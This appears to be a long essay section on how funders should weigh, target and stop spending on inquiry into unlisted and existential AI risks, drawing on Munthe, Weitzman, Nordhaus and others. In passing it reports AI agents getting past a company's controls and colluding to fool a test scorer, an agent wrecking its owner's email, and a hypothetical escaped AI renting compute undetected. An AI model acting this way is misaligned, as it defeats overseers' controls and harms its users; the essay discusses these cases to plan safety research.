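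But people are vulnerable to some things and not others. A country with excellent vaccine factories is less vulnerable to viruses and just as vulnerable to computer attacks. Safeguards therefore differ in how much their designers have to foresee:

| Safeguard | Helps against | What someone must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency funds and trained crisis staff | Most disasters that leave the state working | Very little |
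| Offline backups and manual controls | Most failures of computer systems | That the computers may fail |
| Several different AI models instead of one | Flaws that the models do not share | That a shared model could fail everywhere |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Attackers who order DNA to build a virus | The attackers' method |
| Repairing a known flaw in software | Attacks through that flaw | The exact flaw |

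The safeguards at the top of the table are the best preparation for unknown unknowns. Those lower down usually protect better against the specific danger they target. Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals for biology, that companies screen DNA orders better and governments track dangerous materials, are of this second kind. Both measures work whether or not attackers use AI, but designing them required working out how an attacker would proceed.

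Whether general or targeted safeguards are the better use of money depends partly on how much people know about the hazards. Suppose there are twenty hazards, each responsible for 5 per cent of the expected loss. For the same money, a government can reduce the losses from all of them by 5 per cent or from any one of them by 90 per cent. The general safeguard is slightly better, because it removes 5 per cent of the total expected loss while the targeted one removes 4.5 per cent. If researchers then find that one hazard accounts for half the expected loss, a safeguard targeted at it removes 45 per cent. So the claim that resilience needs no foresight is roughly true of the most general safeguards, but even a little knowledge can make a targeted one far more valuable.

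### Losses with no recovery

Resilience is harder to defend when the loss is permanent, because it depends on somebody being left to recover. It can still help if the disaster has stages. The probability of an irrecoverable loss is

P(shock) × P(no recovery | shock).

If a shock has a 2 per cent chance of happening and a 10 per cent chance of then causing permanent collapse, the overall risk is 0.2 per cent. Halving either probability halves that risk. If a cyberattack shut down the power grid, food stores and manual controls could make permanent collapse less likely by giving people time to restore power.

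Some possible shocks leave no such interval. If an AI system killed everyone, or took permanent control before anyone could respond, the second figure would be 1 however much people had stored, so only prevention would help. Liu and colleagues accept that it is crucial to deal directly with the danger from superintelligence, but they think research on AI risk has focused on it too narrowly. Taleb and colleagues' rule would keep any system that might cause such a shock out of use until its makers had shown it to be safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these systems are realistic enough to justify heavy restrictions. Evidence about what the systems can do might settle that disagreement, which is a reason to keep funding some inquiry even if most of the money goes to resilience.

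## The objection that the investment has no focus

Before paying for evidence about AI, a funder has to decide what the evidence should be about. For a risk that nobody has listed, this looks impossible. The objection can be put in three steps:

1. Nobody can specify a risk that is not yet on anyone's list.
2. A funder can direct money only at questions that somebody can specify.
3. So a funder who pays to investigate unlisted risks must either pick targets arbitrarily or spread the money too thinly to matter.

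The first premise is true by definition, so the objection depends on the second. Listed risks pose a similar problem, because the list is long. If a funder divides $10 million equally among 500 scenarios, each gets $20,000, which is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to pay the participants in one laboratory trial like the one on novices and AI.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

In two blog posts in 2015, Munthe compared people who campaign for work on existential risk to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal argued that if God exists, believers gain eternal salvation and unbelievers suffer eternal damnation, so a rational person should bet on God however weak the evidence. Munthe thought the campaigners similarly argued that the mere possibility of an enormous harm creates a duty to spend heavily on guarding against it. He said they should either explain where the spending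 stops or start attending mass, as Pascal recommended.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, answered him in the book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). According to Munthe, Häggström began with a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods with incompatible demands. If one god rewards people for attending mass and another punishes them for it, the wager supports neither going nor staying away.

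In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe turns this objection against Häggström. Munthe argues that people can also imagine many different ways for nature or human action to cause ultimate harm, so the argument for attending to existential risk does not support any specific action either. We could put all our money into the first existential risk that comes to mind, but by the same reasoning we should also walk into the first church we pass and stay there praying.

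Some precautions against AI conflict, like the demands of jealous gods who punish anyone who worships a rival. If developers publish more of their research, outsiders can find its flaws, but criminals can also learn from it. Someone worried about hidden flaws and someone worried about criminals would want opposite policies. Most precautions don't conflict this way. A company that records what its AI agents do can also test whether its models help people make viruses, and the two precautions compete only for money and staff.

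Munthe answers that each existential risk seems to justify spending everything on it, which would leave no money for other precautions. This is a problem only for a funder who spends everything on one risk. If the first million dollars spent on each risk achieves more than the tenth, she does better by dividing her money. How she could justify stopping at any particular sum is a separate question, which Munthe calls the black hole challenge.

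Häggström also replied that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for any particular religion's account of hell. Munthe objects that this reply assumes an arbitrary threshold below which people may ignore a danger. Such a threshold is also hard to reconcile with the case for working on existential risk, whose advocates want people to take very uncertain dangers seriously because the harm would be so great. One could set a minimum standard of evidence instead, but Munthe sees no way to choose it without first deciding how much to spend on clarifying dangers, which was the original question.

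He is right that any threshold would be arbitrary, but a funder can use evidence without one. Suppose two dangers would be equally bad, but one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and the other 1 in 1,000,000, and a $1 million study of either would cut its risk by a tenth. Studying the more likely danger removes a thousand times as much expected loss, so she should fund that study first, and she can do so without declaring the other danger too unlikely to consider. This reasoning fails for Pascal's hell, because any fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. Human extinction would be enormously bad, but nobody has to treat it as infinitely bad.

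Governments already choose which scenarios to prepare for without agreeing on their probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They recommend choosing AI scenarios the same way, by asking which are plausible, would have serious consequences, and lack adequate preparation. These criteria are rough, but they would shorten a list of 500 scenarios considerably.

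None of this helps with unlisted risks. We have no evidence for one undescribed danger over another, and the possibility that something unknown will destroy humanity gives us no reason to take any particular precaution. Munthe's rejoinder therefore succeeds against anyone who argues directly from unknown dangers to a specific project.

Häggström's remaining reply was that he and, he believes, most other advocates want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe doubts this, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called for existential risk to be a "global priority". Munthe adds in a note that the few enthusiasts tend to devote disproportionate time and energy to existential risks they have chosen arbitrarily. He gives no evidence for this, and it would be hard to collect, because it would have to show how the enthusiasts chose. But it is fair to ask people who work on AI why they chose it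 over, say, engineered pandemics.

### A missing possibility could reverse the answer

Unlisted possibilities also make it hard to tell whether an inquiry would do more good than harm. People are unaware of many of the long-term consequences of their actions, and one of those consequences might be bad enough to outweigh an action's benefits. For example, a public institute that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities might train people who then leave to build more dangerous systems. Somebody has already thought of that consequence, but the argument from unawareness is about consequences that nobody has thought of.

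Suppose the known consequences of a research programme add up to a benefit of 10, while the unlisted ones could be worth anything from −50 to 50. The total is then between −40 and 60. If better management raises the known benefit to 12, the range becomes −38 to 62, and the funder still cannot tell whether the programme is worthwhile. Philosophers call this "insensitivity to mild sweetening", because a small improvement does not make the answer clear.

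The unlisted benefits and harms may not cancel out, and there are reasons to expect an imbalance in each direction. The history of technology may contain more unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits, which would count against acting. But people may also notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, so their lists would make acting look worse than it is. Nothing shows that these two considerations are equally strong.

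This argument mainly challenges longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future have particular moral importance. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend longtermism, reply that unawareness resembles ordinary ignorance. A decision can be reasonable given what someone knew, even if she would have decided differently had she known more. They illustrate the problem with people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people would probably not have considered the benefits of science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force.

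Greaves and MacAskill explain why we might not blame these people, but their reply gives little help to someone who suspects she is in the same position. They also suggest adding a catch-all to the list, which brings back the problem of what probability and value to give it.

An advocate of inquiry could answer that learning is an exception, because it keeps options open for people who will know more. This answer assumes that those people will use their options well and the inquiry will leave them better informed. If unlisted consequences make everything else doubtful, they make both assumptions doubtful too.

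Still, the argument from unawareness cannot show that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Building a hospital also has long-term consequences that no one has thought of, and so does leaving the money in the bank. Consistent defenders of the argument therefore suspend judgement about which act is best for the far future, so they have no more reason to oppose an inquiry than to support it.

The argument is also much weaker over short periods. A doctor treating a headache does not need to know how the treatment will affect people in a million years, and neither does a company that tests an AI system to protect next month's users. The argument is much stronger against someone who justifies the same test by its benefits to all future generations.

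A recent proposal called "bracketing" would let people set aside the consequences they have no idea about and compare their options by the rest. The company would then judge its test by the effect on users over the next few years. But people can divide up the consequences in more than one way, and the best option may depend on how they do it.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, raise a more manageable version of the worry. They warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers who study existential risk will recommend measures that harm humanity on balance. They blame several features of the field, including simple models that consider one threat at a time. Their remedies include stating moral and factual assumptions openly and borrowing methods from fields such as disaster research. Funders can act on this warning, for instance by paying someone outside a project to list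 the ways it could backfire. That person will miss some, but each one she finds gives the project's designers a specific problem to try to fix.

### Whether the future distracts from the present

Another complaint is that research on possible catastrophes takes attention and money from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* have both made similar arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument and reconstructs it in two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk from AI has four effects on business and politics. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from present harms. The table lists the four effects and some of the paper's replies.

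| Claimed effect of talk about existential risk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment. | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. |
| It lets technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation. | Executives were already powerful, and those in industries such as tobacco usually played risks down. |
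| It lets companies steer discussion towards the future. | Companies also respond to present harms. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. |
| It leads politicians to legislate for future AI. | California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. |

They add that the four effects, even if real, need not cause much distraction, because attention to one kind of risk can increase attention to others. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone concerned with present harms might prioritise removing biased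 or abusive material from training data, which might be ineffective against an existential risk.

One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Their replies may still be right, but several rest on single examples. The California governor's veto, for instance, shows that a politician can reject a bill about future catastrophes, but not how much of the legislators' time the bill had already taken.

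The Distraction Argument is also mostly about public discussion, while a funder has to allocate money and staff. Public interest in AI can grow, but an hour a tester spends on one project is unavailable for another. Suppose an institute has ten testers checking recruitment software for bias. If it moves two of them to a search for unlisted dangers, it does a fifth less work on bias. If it instead hires two new people with money that would otherwise have gone to a data centre, its work on bias is unchanged. So whether the search displaces work on present harms depends on where its money and people come from. If skilled testers are scarce, even new money may only move them from one project to another.

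Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are much more sympathetic to the complaint. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from a search of two academic databases in September 2024. They found that many of the papers compared AI with people in misleading ways, and that a considerable proportion assumed AI might become conscious or self-aware. Calculations of the probability or date of a disaster were very common, and the reviewers think such numbers make guesses seem objective. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and political conditions that an uncontrollable AI would depend on.

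On this basis they describe the scenarios as "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so giving it to one possible future always takes it from another or from a present problem. They want researchers to think less about the worst imaginable outcome and more about how AI fits into society now, including who owns the infrastructure. They assert the limit on attention as a general truth without measuring it, whereas Swoboda and colleagues at least cite some data suggesting otherwise.

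The review is a useful warning about the papers, but a weaker argument against paying for evidence. If a scenario is speculative because nobody has checked what it depends on, a researcher could check. For example, a researcher could study whether an AI system that escaped from a company could rent enough computing power to keep running unnoticed. This would require finding out how cloud companies verify their customers and detect unusual bills. The question is specific, it concerns the infrastructure that Bareis and colleagues say researchers neglect, and the answer would also help the companies catch ordinary criminals.

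They acknowledge that their databases do not cover every publication or point of view, and that critics of existential-risk research seem to publish elsewhere. Many studies of how AI systems actually behave also appear elsewhere, in company reports and papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The search also took place almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack shows that AI agents can get past a company's controls, whether or not they are conscious, though it does not show that AI could end humanity.

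### What a search can specify

Money does not have to go to a specified question, because a search can be planned without knowing its results. A ship surveying the sea floor follows a planned course with chosen instruments, although nobody on board knows what it will find. *Agents of Chaos* chose the agents, the testers and the length of the exercise without knowing that one agent would wreck its owner's email.

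A funder does not have to divide her money among all the scenarios either, because one instrument can serve many of them. An independent record of agents' files, messages and network traffic could reveal cheating, data theft, sabotage or a form of cooperation that nobody had predicted. Sarma and colleagues list investments that they think governments should make whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different design. These include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination.

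The number of scenarios an investment helps in can greatly change its value. Suppose there are forty scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance. A study dedicated to one scenario would be worth 200 if that scenario happened, so its expected value is 2. A monitoring team would be worth only 50 in any one scenario, but it would help in all forty, so its expected value is 40 × 0.01 × 50 = 20. If it helped in only four, its expected value would also be 2. The claim that an instrument helps in many scenarios therefore needs checking in each case.

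People can take the idea too far by concluding that nobody needs to study extreme scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues discuss one such argument, the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as careless design, reckless use and weak regulation. Since we have other reasons to correct those failings, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. They reply that researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For example, a company might work hard to stop its staff from sharing passwords but never ask whether they would recognise a conspiracy among AI agents.

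Every instrument also misses something. A record of network traffic would not reveal that banks were slowly becoming dependent on the same few models, or that AI companies were gaining political power. Someone who chooses an instrument is betting on where the surprises will come from, and the bet depends partly on what she would consider a disaster.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential definitions of existential risk reflect the values of a small, unrepresentative group. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it permanently failed to reach an extremely advanced level of technology. The term would therefore cover both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress. Many people would be content with the second future and would see no reason to look for possible causes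 of it.

Their remedy is to include a wider range of approaches and make decisions about risk more democratic. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend bringing economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into AI forecasting, because they could notice what current specialists overlook. A more varied group may be slower to agree on a plan, but its members are less likely to miss the same things if they look in different places.

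### Which decision would change

A search can have a clear plan and still waste money. One way to judge a search is to test its decision relevance. Before paying, the funder asks which decision the results might change, who will make it and when, and what kind of result would lead them to choose differently. Evidence that could not change any decision has no value for making one, as the value-of-information calculation showed.

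Sarma and colleagues apply this idea to forecasts of AGI. They observe that officials have used forecasts too little, partly because most forecasts do not show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether she can change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a particular investment or diplomatic agreement would affect the arrival of AGI.

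A very accurate study can fail the test. Suppose researchers could narrow the estimated arrival of AGI from between 2030 and 2060 to between 2038 and 2042. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should support AI research and train talented people regardless of when AGI arrives. The study would be worth nothing to an official who agrees and is responsible only for those programmes. It could be worth a great deal to another official who is considering strict safety rules that make sense only if AGI is close.

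The kind of evidence also has to suit the decision. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, even before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is already a concern. Governments can base help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages, although they need to prepare the programmes in advance. A wage survey would therefore be a good investment for a labour ministry but a poor one for an agency that decides how to secure a new model.

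It is hard to be sure that a result would change a decision, even when someone claims it would. AI systems have passed professional exams and earned top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but Sarma and colleagues point out that no single achievement of this kind led to a dramatic change in policy. They are therefore wary of thresholds meant to trigger an automatic response. A funder should ask the decision-makers, as well as the researchers, what would change the decision.

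People can often name the decision that an open-ended search would inform, even though nobody can say what the search will find. For example, a company might search for unlisted dangers to help it decide whether to release a model. Suppose the search costs 6 and has a 5 per cent chance of finding something that lets the company make a better decision, with an average gain of 400. The search is worth 0.05 × 400 = 20, more than three times its cost. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the search is worth 4 and loses 2 on average. It breaks even at 1.5 per cent.

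The value of a find depends on how likely people are to act on it. A find that would save 800 is worth 400 if managers would act on it half the time, and 200 if they would act on it a quarter of the time. The table compares the value of the search in each case with its cost of 6.

| Chance of a find | Managers act half the time | Managers act a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10 |
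| 3% | 12 | 6 |
| 1.5% | 6 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 2 |

Doubling the chance that managers act is worth as much as doubling the chance that the search succeeds, and it may be cheaper. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI needed a better response to its warnings more than a better search.

These percentages are guesses, and they are hard to improve using the results of past searches. Even if each search had a 20 per cent chance of finding something, ten in a row would all fail about one time in nine. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below 1.5 per cent, a funder would need about 200 consecutive failures, at a total cost of about 1,200. By then, AI systems would have changed so much that the early results might be of little help in estimating the next search's chance of success.

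Spending on unlisted risks therefore does not have to be arbitrary, although the objection is right that evidence alone often cannot determine which search to fund. The test of decision relevance can still eliminate some projects without estimating probabilities, because a search fails the test if nobody would act on a find, however likely a find is. For the rest, the break-even figure at least shows what a funder has to believe to justify the search. Someone who refuses to fund the search in the example is also guessing, because she assumes that the chance of a find is below 1.5 per cent or that a find would be worth less than 400.

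The same method can be used to compare the open-ended search with work on present harms. Suppose an audit of recruitment software also costs 6 and would reliably produce a benefit of 15. A funder who can afford just one project should choose the search only if she thinks it has more than a 3.75 per cent chance of finding something. If she has no idea whether that chance is 1 or 5 per cent, it is reasonable to choose the audit.

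An advocate of the search can always reverse that choice by assigning a higher value to a find. If a find might help prevent a catastrophe and is therefore worth 40,000 instead of 400, the search breaks even at a 0.015 per cent chance of success, and almost any project would pass. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every additional investment in safety by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. The funder can reasonably ask how the find would change a decision, and how much of the 40,000 that decision would save.

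## The objection that the investment has no stopping point

A funder who has chosen a worthwhile inquiry still has to decide when to end it. Researchers can always run one more test, and if the danger is human extinction, one more test seems worth the cost. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe argues that people who reason this way can never justify stopping.

### The black hole challenge

His argument can be set out in five steps:

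1. Every real decision involves a knowledge gap, so the person deciding can either act now or pay to narrow the gap first.
2. In ordinary cases, reaching a decision eventually matters more than knowing more.
3. An ultimate harm would destroy everything of value, or almost everything, so there is an extraordinary reason to clarify even a vague possibility of it.
4. Nothing that people could gain by deciding sooner is as important as avoiding such a harm, so reaching a decision never matters more than making sure.
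5. So no further expense on clarifying the danger ever seems unjustified.

Munthe thinks there must be some limit to the investment, and he challenges anyone who takes existential risk seriously to justify one. In his earlier lecture slides, the "black hole" was space technology. People may need it to escape a ruined planet or a meteorite, but it could absorb all the money there is, "possibly to no good at all".

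For ordinary risks, institutions decide when to stop gathering evidence without much theory. Courts have rules of procedure that bring a case to an end, and drug regulators specify the kind of evidence a company must supply. Nobody can prove exactly how many trials a regulator should require, but patients need a decision, so a routine that produces one at a reasonable point is good enough. Munthe thinks this defence fails for existential risks because it assumes that the need for a decision eventually outweighs the need for certainty.

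### Why cheaper inquiries and probability thresholds do not help

Steel's efficiency condition requires a funder to choose the cheaper of two precautions, but it doesn't specify how much precaution to buy. Munthe adds that a funder facing an existential risk could follow the condition and still lose "every last cent".

Another proposal is to ignore any danger whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, which risk analysts call a *de minimis* rule. Munthe objected in his exchange with Häggström over Pascal's wager that the threshold would be arbitrary. A threshold that ignored the size of the harm would also give strange results. If it were set at 1 in a million, it would exclude a 1 in 2 million chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 4,000 lives. Yet a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing ten people would qualify for study, although the expected loss is 0.00002 lives.

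Philosophers of precaution more often require a minimum level of harm, for instance by considering only irreversible catastrophes. This shortens the list of dangers, but it would remove existential risks last.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He proved what he called the "dismal theorem", which states that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to what people should give up now to protect themselves against a future catastrophe.

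The theorem depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Economists usually assume that money matters more to people the less they have. In one common version, each time people's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them. If each disaster in a series leaves people with half as much as the previous one and is a tenth as likely, its contribution to the expected value of an extra dollar is 4 × 1/10, or 0.4, times the previous one's. The contributions shrink, and their total is finite. If each disaster is instead a third as likely as the previous one, the contributions grow by a factor of 4/3 each time, and the total has no limit.

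Weitzman's main claim is that probabilities do fall too slowly when people have to learn them from experience. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. If people knew the curve's width, they could safely ignore the most extreme disasters. But they have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and allowing for error in that estimate makes the tails fat. Far enough out, each disaster in the series is almost as likely as the one before, so the total is infinite. More observations make the extremes less likely but never remove the problem, because people have hardly any data about events far outside their experience.

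To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below some minimum, which he derives from the value people place on survival. Studies of how much people pay to avoid a small risk of death suggest that a life is worth very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. The survival of civilisation is presumably worth more, but nobody knows how much more. If it is worth *V* times annual consumption and the chance of losing it is *p*, then in his model people should be willing to give up the following share of their consumption to remove the danger:

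*pV* / (1 + *pV*).

Weitzman works out one case, with *V* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.5 per cent, and gets 83 per cent. The same formula gives the other two rows below.

| Value of civilisation, in years of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance of losing it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

These answers are all finite, but they range from a third of everything to nearly all of it, depending entirely on a number that nobody can measure.

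Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes, though he worries more about the climate. He is less concerned about asteroids because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Advanced AI is closer to climate change in this respect, because its risks are harder to estimate.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many real uncertainties. He developed the objection in a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), which makes three main criticisms.

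The first objection is that the theorem would justify enormous spending to remove even a negligible risk of extinction. Suppose an asteroid that would kill everyone might hit the Earth, and people could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller. Nordhaus thinks real societies would accept a tiny chance of extinction if the only way to remove it were ruinously expensive, so he would treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

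His second criticism is that the tails have to be very fat, not just fat. He examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 per cent of cases, but on his calculations larger falls become rare quickly enough for the total to stay finite. The total would be infinite only if people were much more averse to risk than they normally are. He also used ice cores to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

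The evidence on output is less reassuring than it looks, because all 188 countries were in a world where trade and aid continued, and a record of survivors cannot include an extinction. The ice cores are better evidence because they put a physical limit on the danger, but nobody has equivalent evidence for AI. Nordhaus accepts that economists should stay alert to extreme events, and he includes "robotic enslavement" among his examples.

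His most useful criticism for deciding when to stop is that an unlimited loss need not justify unlimited spending. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, the enormous damage they would cause should not affect the budget. The budget should depend on how much difference the next dollar would make, and the theorem does not include any policy.

As a practical check, Nordhaus suggests seeing whether the best policy settles as planners account for rarer events. For example, a city that bans building near an earthquake fault could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then 1,000, then 10,000. If the safe distance settles at around 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes hardly affect the policy. If it keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, there is no best policy to find.

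In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already conceded that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But he argued that the problem remains even when the amount is finite, because that amount depends on obscure assumptions about the worst cases. The table above supports his argument.

Even if the dismal theorem holds in full, though, it gives a reason to prevent catastrophes, not necessarily to study them. If the expected loss is infinite both before and after a study, the study hasn't reduced it. Munthe's challenge is about paying for knowledge, so the answer also depends on how much people would learn.

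### How many rounds are worth buying

To test the challenge, suppose each round of inquiry into an AI system costs 1 and halves a 1 per cent chance of harm, because developers fix whatever the researchers find. A round is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than 1.

| Round | Chance of harm afterwards | Value of the round if the harm is 1,000 | Value of the round if the harm is 1,000,000 |
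|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 1.25 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.63 | 625 |
| 13 | 0.00012% | 0.001 | 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.00006% | 0.0006 | 0.61 |

The funder should stop after the third round if the harm is 1,000 and after the thirteenth if it is 1,000,000. A harm a thousand times as large justifies only ten more rounds, because ten halvings reduce the chance about a thousandfold. Even for a harm of a trillion, she should stop after 33 rounds. Every round pays for itself only if the harm is infinite.

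The other way to get an endless commitment is for the returns not to shrink. Suppose each round removes 0.0001 percentage points of the danger, however many rounds came before. With a harm of a trillion, every round is worth a million times its cost. The funder should continue until the danger is gone, after 10,000 rounds, or until she runs out of money.

Returns might also stay high because new dangers keep appearing. If every new AI model brings a new 1 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000, three rounds are worth buying for each model. The spending never ends, but it stays at 3 per model and does not use up the whole budget.

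The conclusion that the spending has no limit requires either infinite harm or constant returns, and Munthe does not explicitly assume either. He writes of "virtually unlimited reasons" and an "(almost) infinitely powerful" pull, but an almost infinite harm is finite, and if returns shrink, a finite harm justifies only a finite number of rounds of research. He defines ultimate harm as the loss of everything valuable, or nearly everything, which is infinite only if what exists now, or might exist later, has infinite value. He does not discuss how much researchers learn from each successive round.

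He could reply that the example assumes what people don't know. Under epistemic indeterminacy, nobody can tell whether the next round would halve the danger, reveal a worse one or achieve nothing. That is true, and it makes the stopping point unclear, but it is no reason to assume that the returns stay high forever. If the harm could be anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the right place to stop is somewhere between the third round and the thirteenth, and we may not have enough evidence to tell where.

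This weaker version of the challenge is still serious, and it resembles Weitzman's answer to Nordhaus. There is a limit, but calculating it requires numbers that people have to guess. Munthe's two proposals for escaping the black hole are more convincing as ways of choosing a point within such a range.

### A "good enough" option

His first proposal comes from his theory of the ethics of risk. Suppose society is deciding whether to use a technology T, and has ten options. O0 is to use T immediately and O9 is never to use it. O1 to O8 are to spend increasing amounts of time and money clarifying the danger before deciding.

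Suppose O5 is "good enough", considering everything at stake, including the value of making a well-founded decision. Choosing less inquiry than O5 is then irresponsible to some degree, and it is harder to excuse because O5 was available. Anyone who goes beyond O5 makes sacrifices for the sake of precaution that become increasingly hard to justify. People who choose O5 investigate for a fair amount of time and then decide whether to use T, knowing that they could have learned more.

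How much precaution is reasonable also depends on what people already have. Munthe gives the example of a new drug for a serious condition. If there is no existing treatment, doctors should not delay the drug for long, although they still have to check that its side effects are not worse than the disease. If a decent treatment exists, they can wait for better evidence.

The comparison applies well to AI, because a company whose customers already have a capable model gives up less by delaying its successor. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, its customers could still use the earlier Astra. The case for delay would be weaker if the new model could do something urgent that no existing system could, such as find a treatment for a spreading disease.

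"Good enough" is hard to define. Munthe considers defining it in each situation as a compromise among the available options, but he finds this implausible. If people already lived for 300 years and a risky technology might extend their lives to 400 or 500, every option would be more than good enough, whereas none would be if the figures were 30, 40 and 50 years. A compromise is also impossible to locate when one consideration is almost infinitely strong, because the middle of the range is then almost infinitely far away.

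He therefore prefers an absolute standard, which limits what people should sacrifice to insure against ultimate harm. For example, they should not close public services or neglect clean drinking water to pay for a future escape to the stars. But he admits that he has not worked out a theory of what sets the limit, and that one may be impossible. Even if somebody produced such a theory, it would be controversial.

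AI companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small, though never zero. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that even the best practice Anthropic is aiming for is "woefully inadequate". The two men could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough.

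A numerical limit would clarify the disagreement but not settle it. Huw Price's standard from aviation, one serious accident in 10 million flights, is an absolute limit of the kind Munthe wants. In the halving example, getting from 1 per cent to below 1 in 10 million would take 17 rounds, which is four more than a harm of 1,000,000 justifies but too few for a harm of a trillion.

### Exit points

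Munthe's second proposal relies on psychology instead of moral theory. He thinks people are reluctant to start a long, ambitious project with vague goals, and more willing if it has a concrete plan with conditions for stopping. Once they have started, they tend to find new reasons to continue unless they set those conditions in advance.

For existential risks, reluctance to start is a bigger problem than failure to stop. Munthe expects most people to be so overwhelmed by these risks that they spend nothing on them, even though in theory the risks could take up all available resources. People are more likely to accept a plan with an exit point because it limits their commitment. For lesser risks, an exit point prevents an inquiry from continuing after it has stopped being useful.

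Munthe cites no studies for these claims and trusts readers to think of examples. That is thin evidence for an argument that depends on how people behave. But the proposal has an advantage over the first, because an exit point chosen for practical reasons only has to be "reasonably well placed".

In the halving example, if the harm is 1,000,000, stopping after 13 rounds leaves a total cost of about 14.2, with 13 for the inquiry and 1.2 in expected loss. Stopping three rounds late raises the total to about 16.2, and stopping three rounds early raises it to about 19.8. Both errors are tolerable, but a funder who stopped after three rounds because she thought the harm was only 1,000 would face a total of 1,253. So a somewhat arbitrary stopping point does little damage, as Munthe hopes, provided that people know roughly how large the harm would be. If they are unsure, and the rounds are cheap,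 it is safer to stop late.

Munthe concludes that exit points are "slightly" more promising than the good-enough option. He leaves open what the exit points should be and does not explain how to stop people from moving them.

### What an exit point for a frontier model would state

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Suppose a company wants to know whether copies of its new model will secretly cooperate to fool a test's scorer, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Before it starts the inquiry, it could write down the following:

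- Researchers will carry out 3,000 runs in which the copies have an opportunity to cooperate.
- If they find no attempt, the company will treat this question as closed and go on to its other release checks.
- If they find even one, the company will keep the model back, try to correct the behaviour and start the runs again.
- The inquiry will end after eight weeks or when it has cost $5 million. If the runs are incomplete by then, the company will decide on the evidence it has, and will not release the model unless a named committee explains in writing why that evidence is sufficient.
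- Only the same committee can extend the inquiry, and only once.

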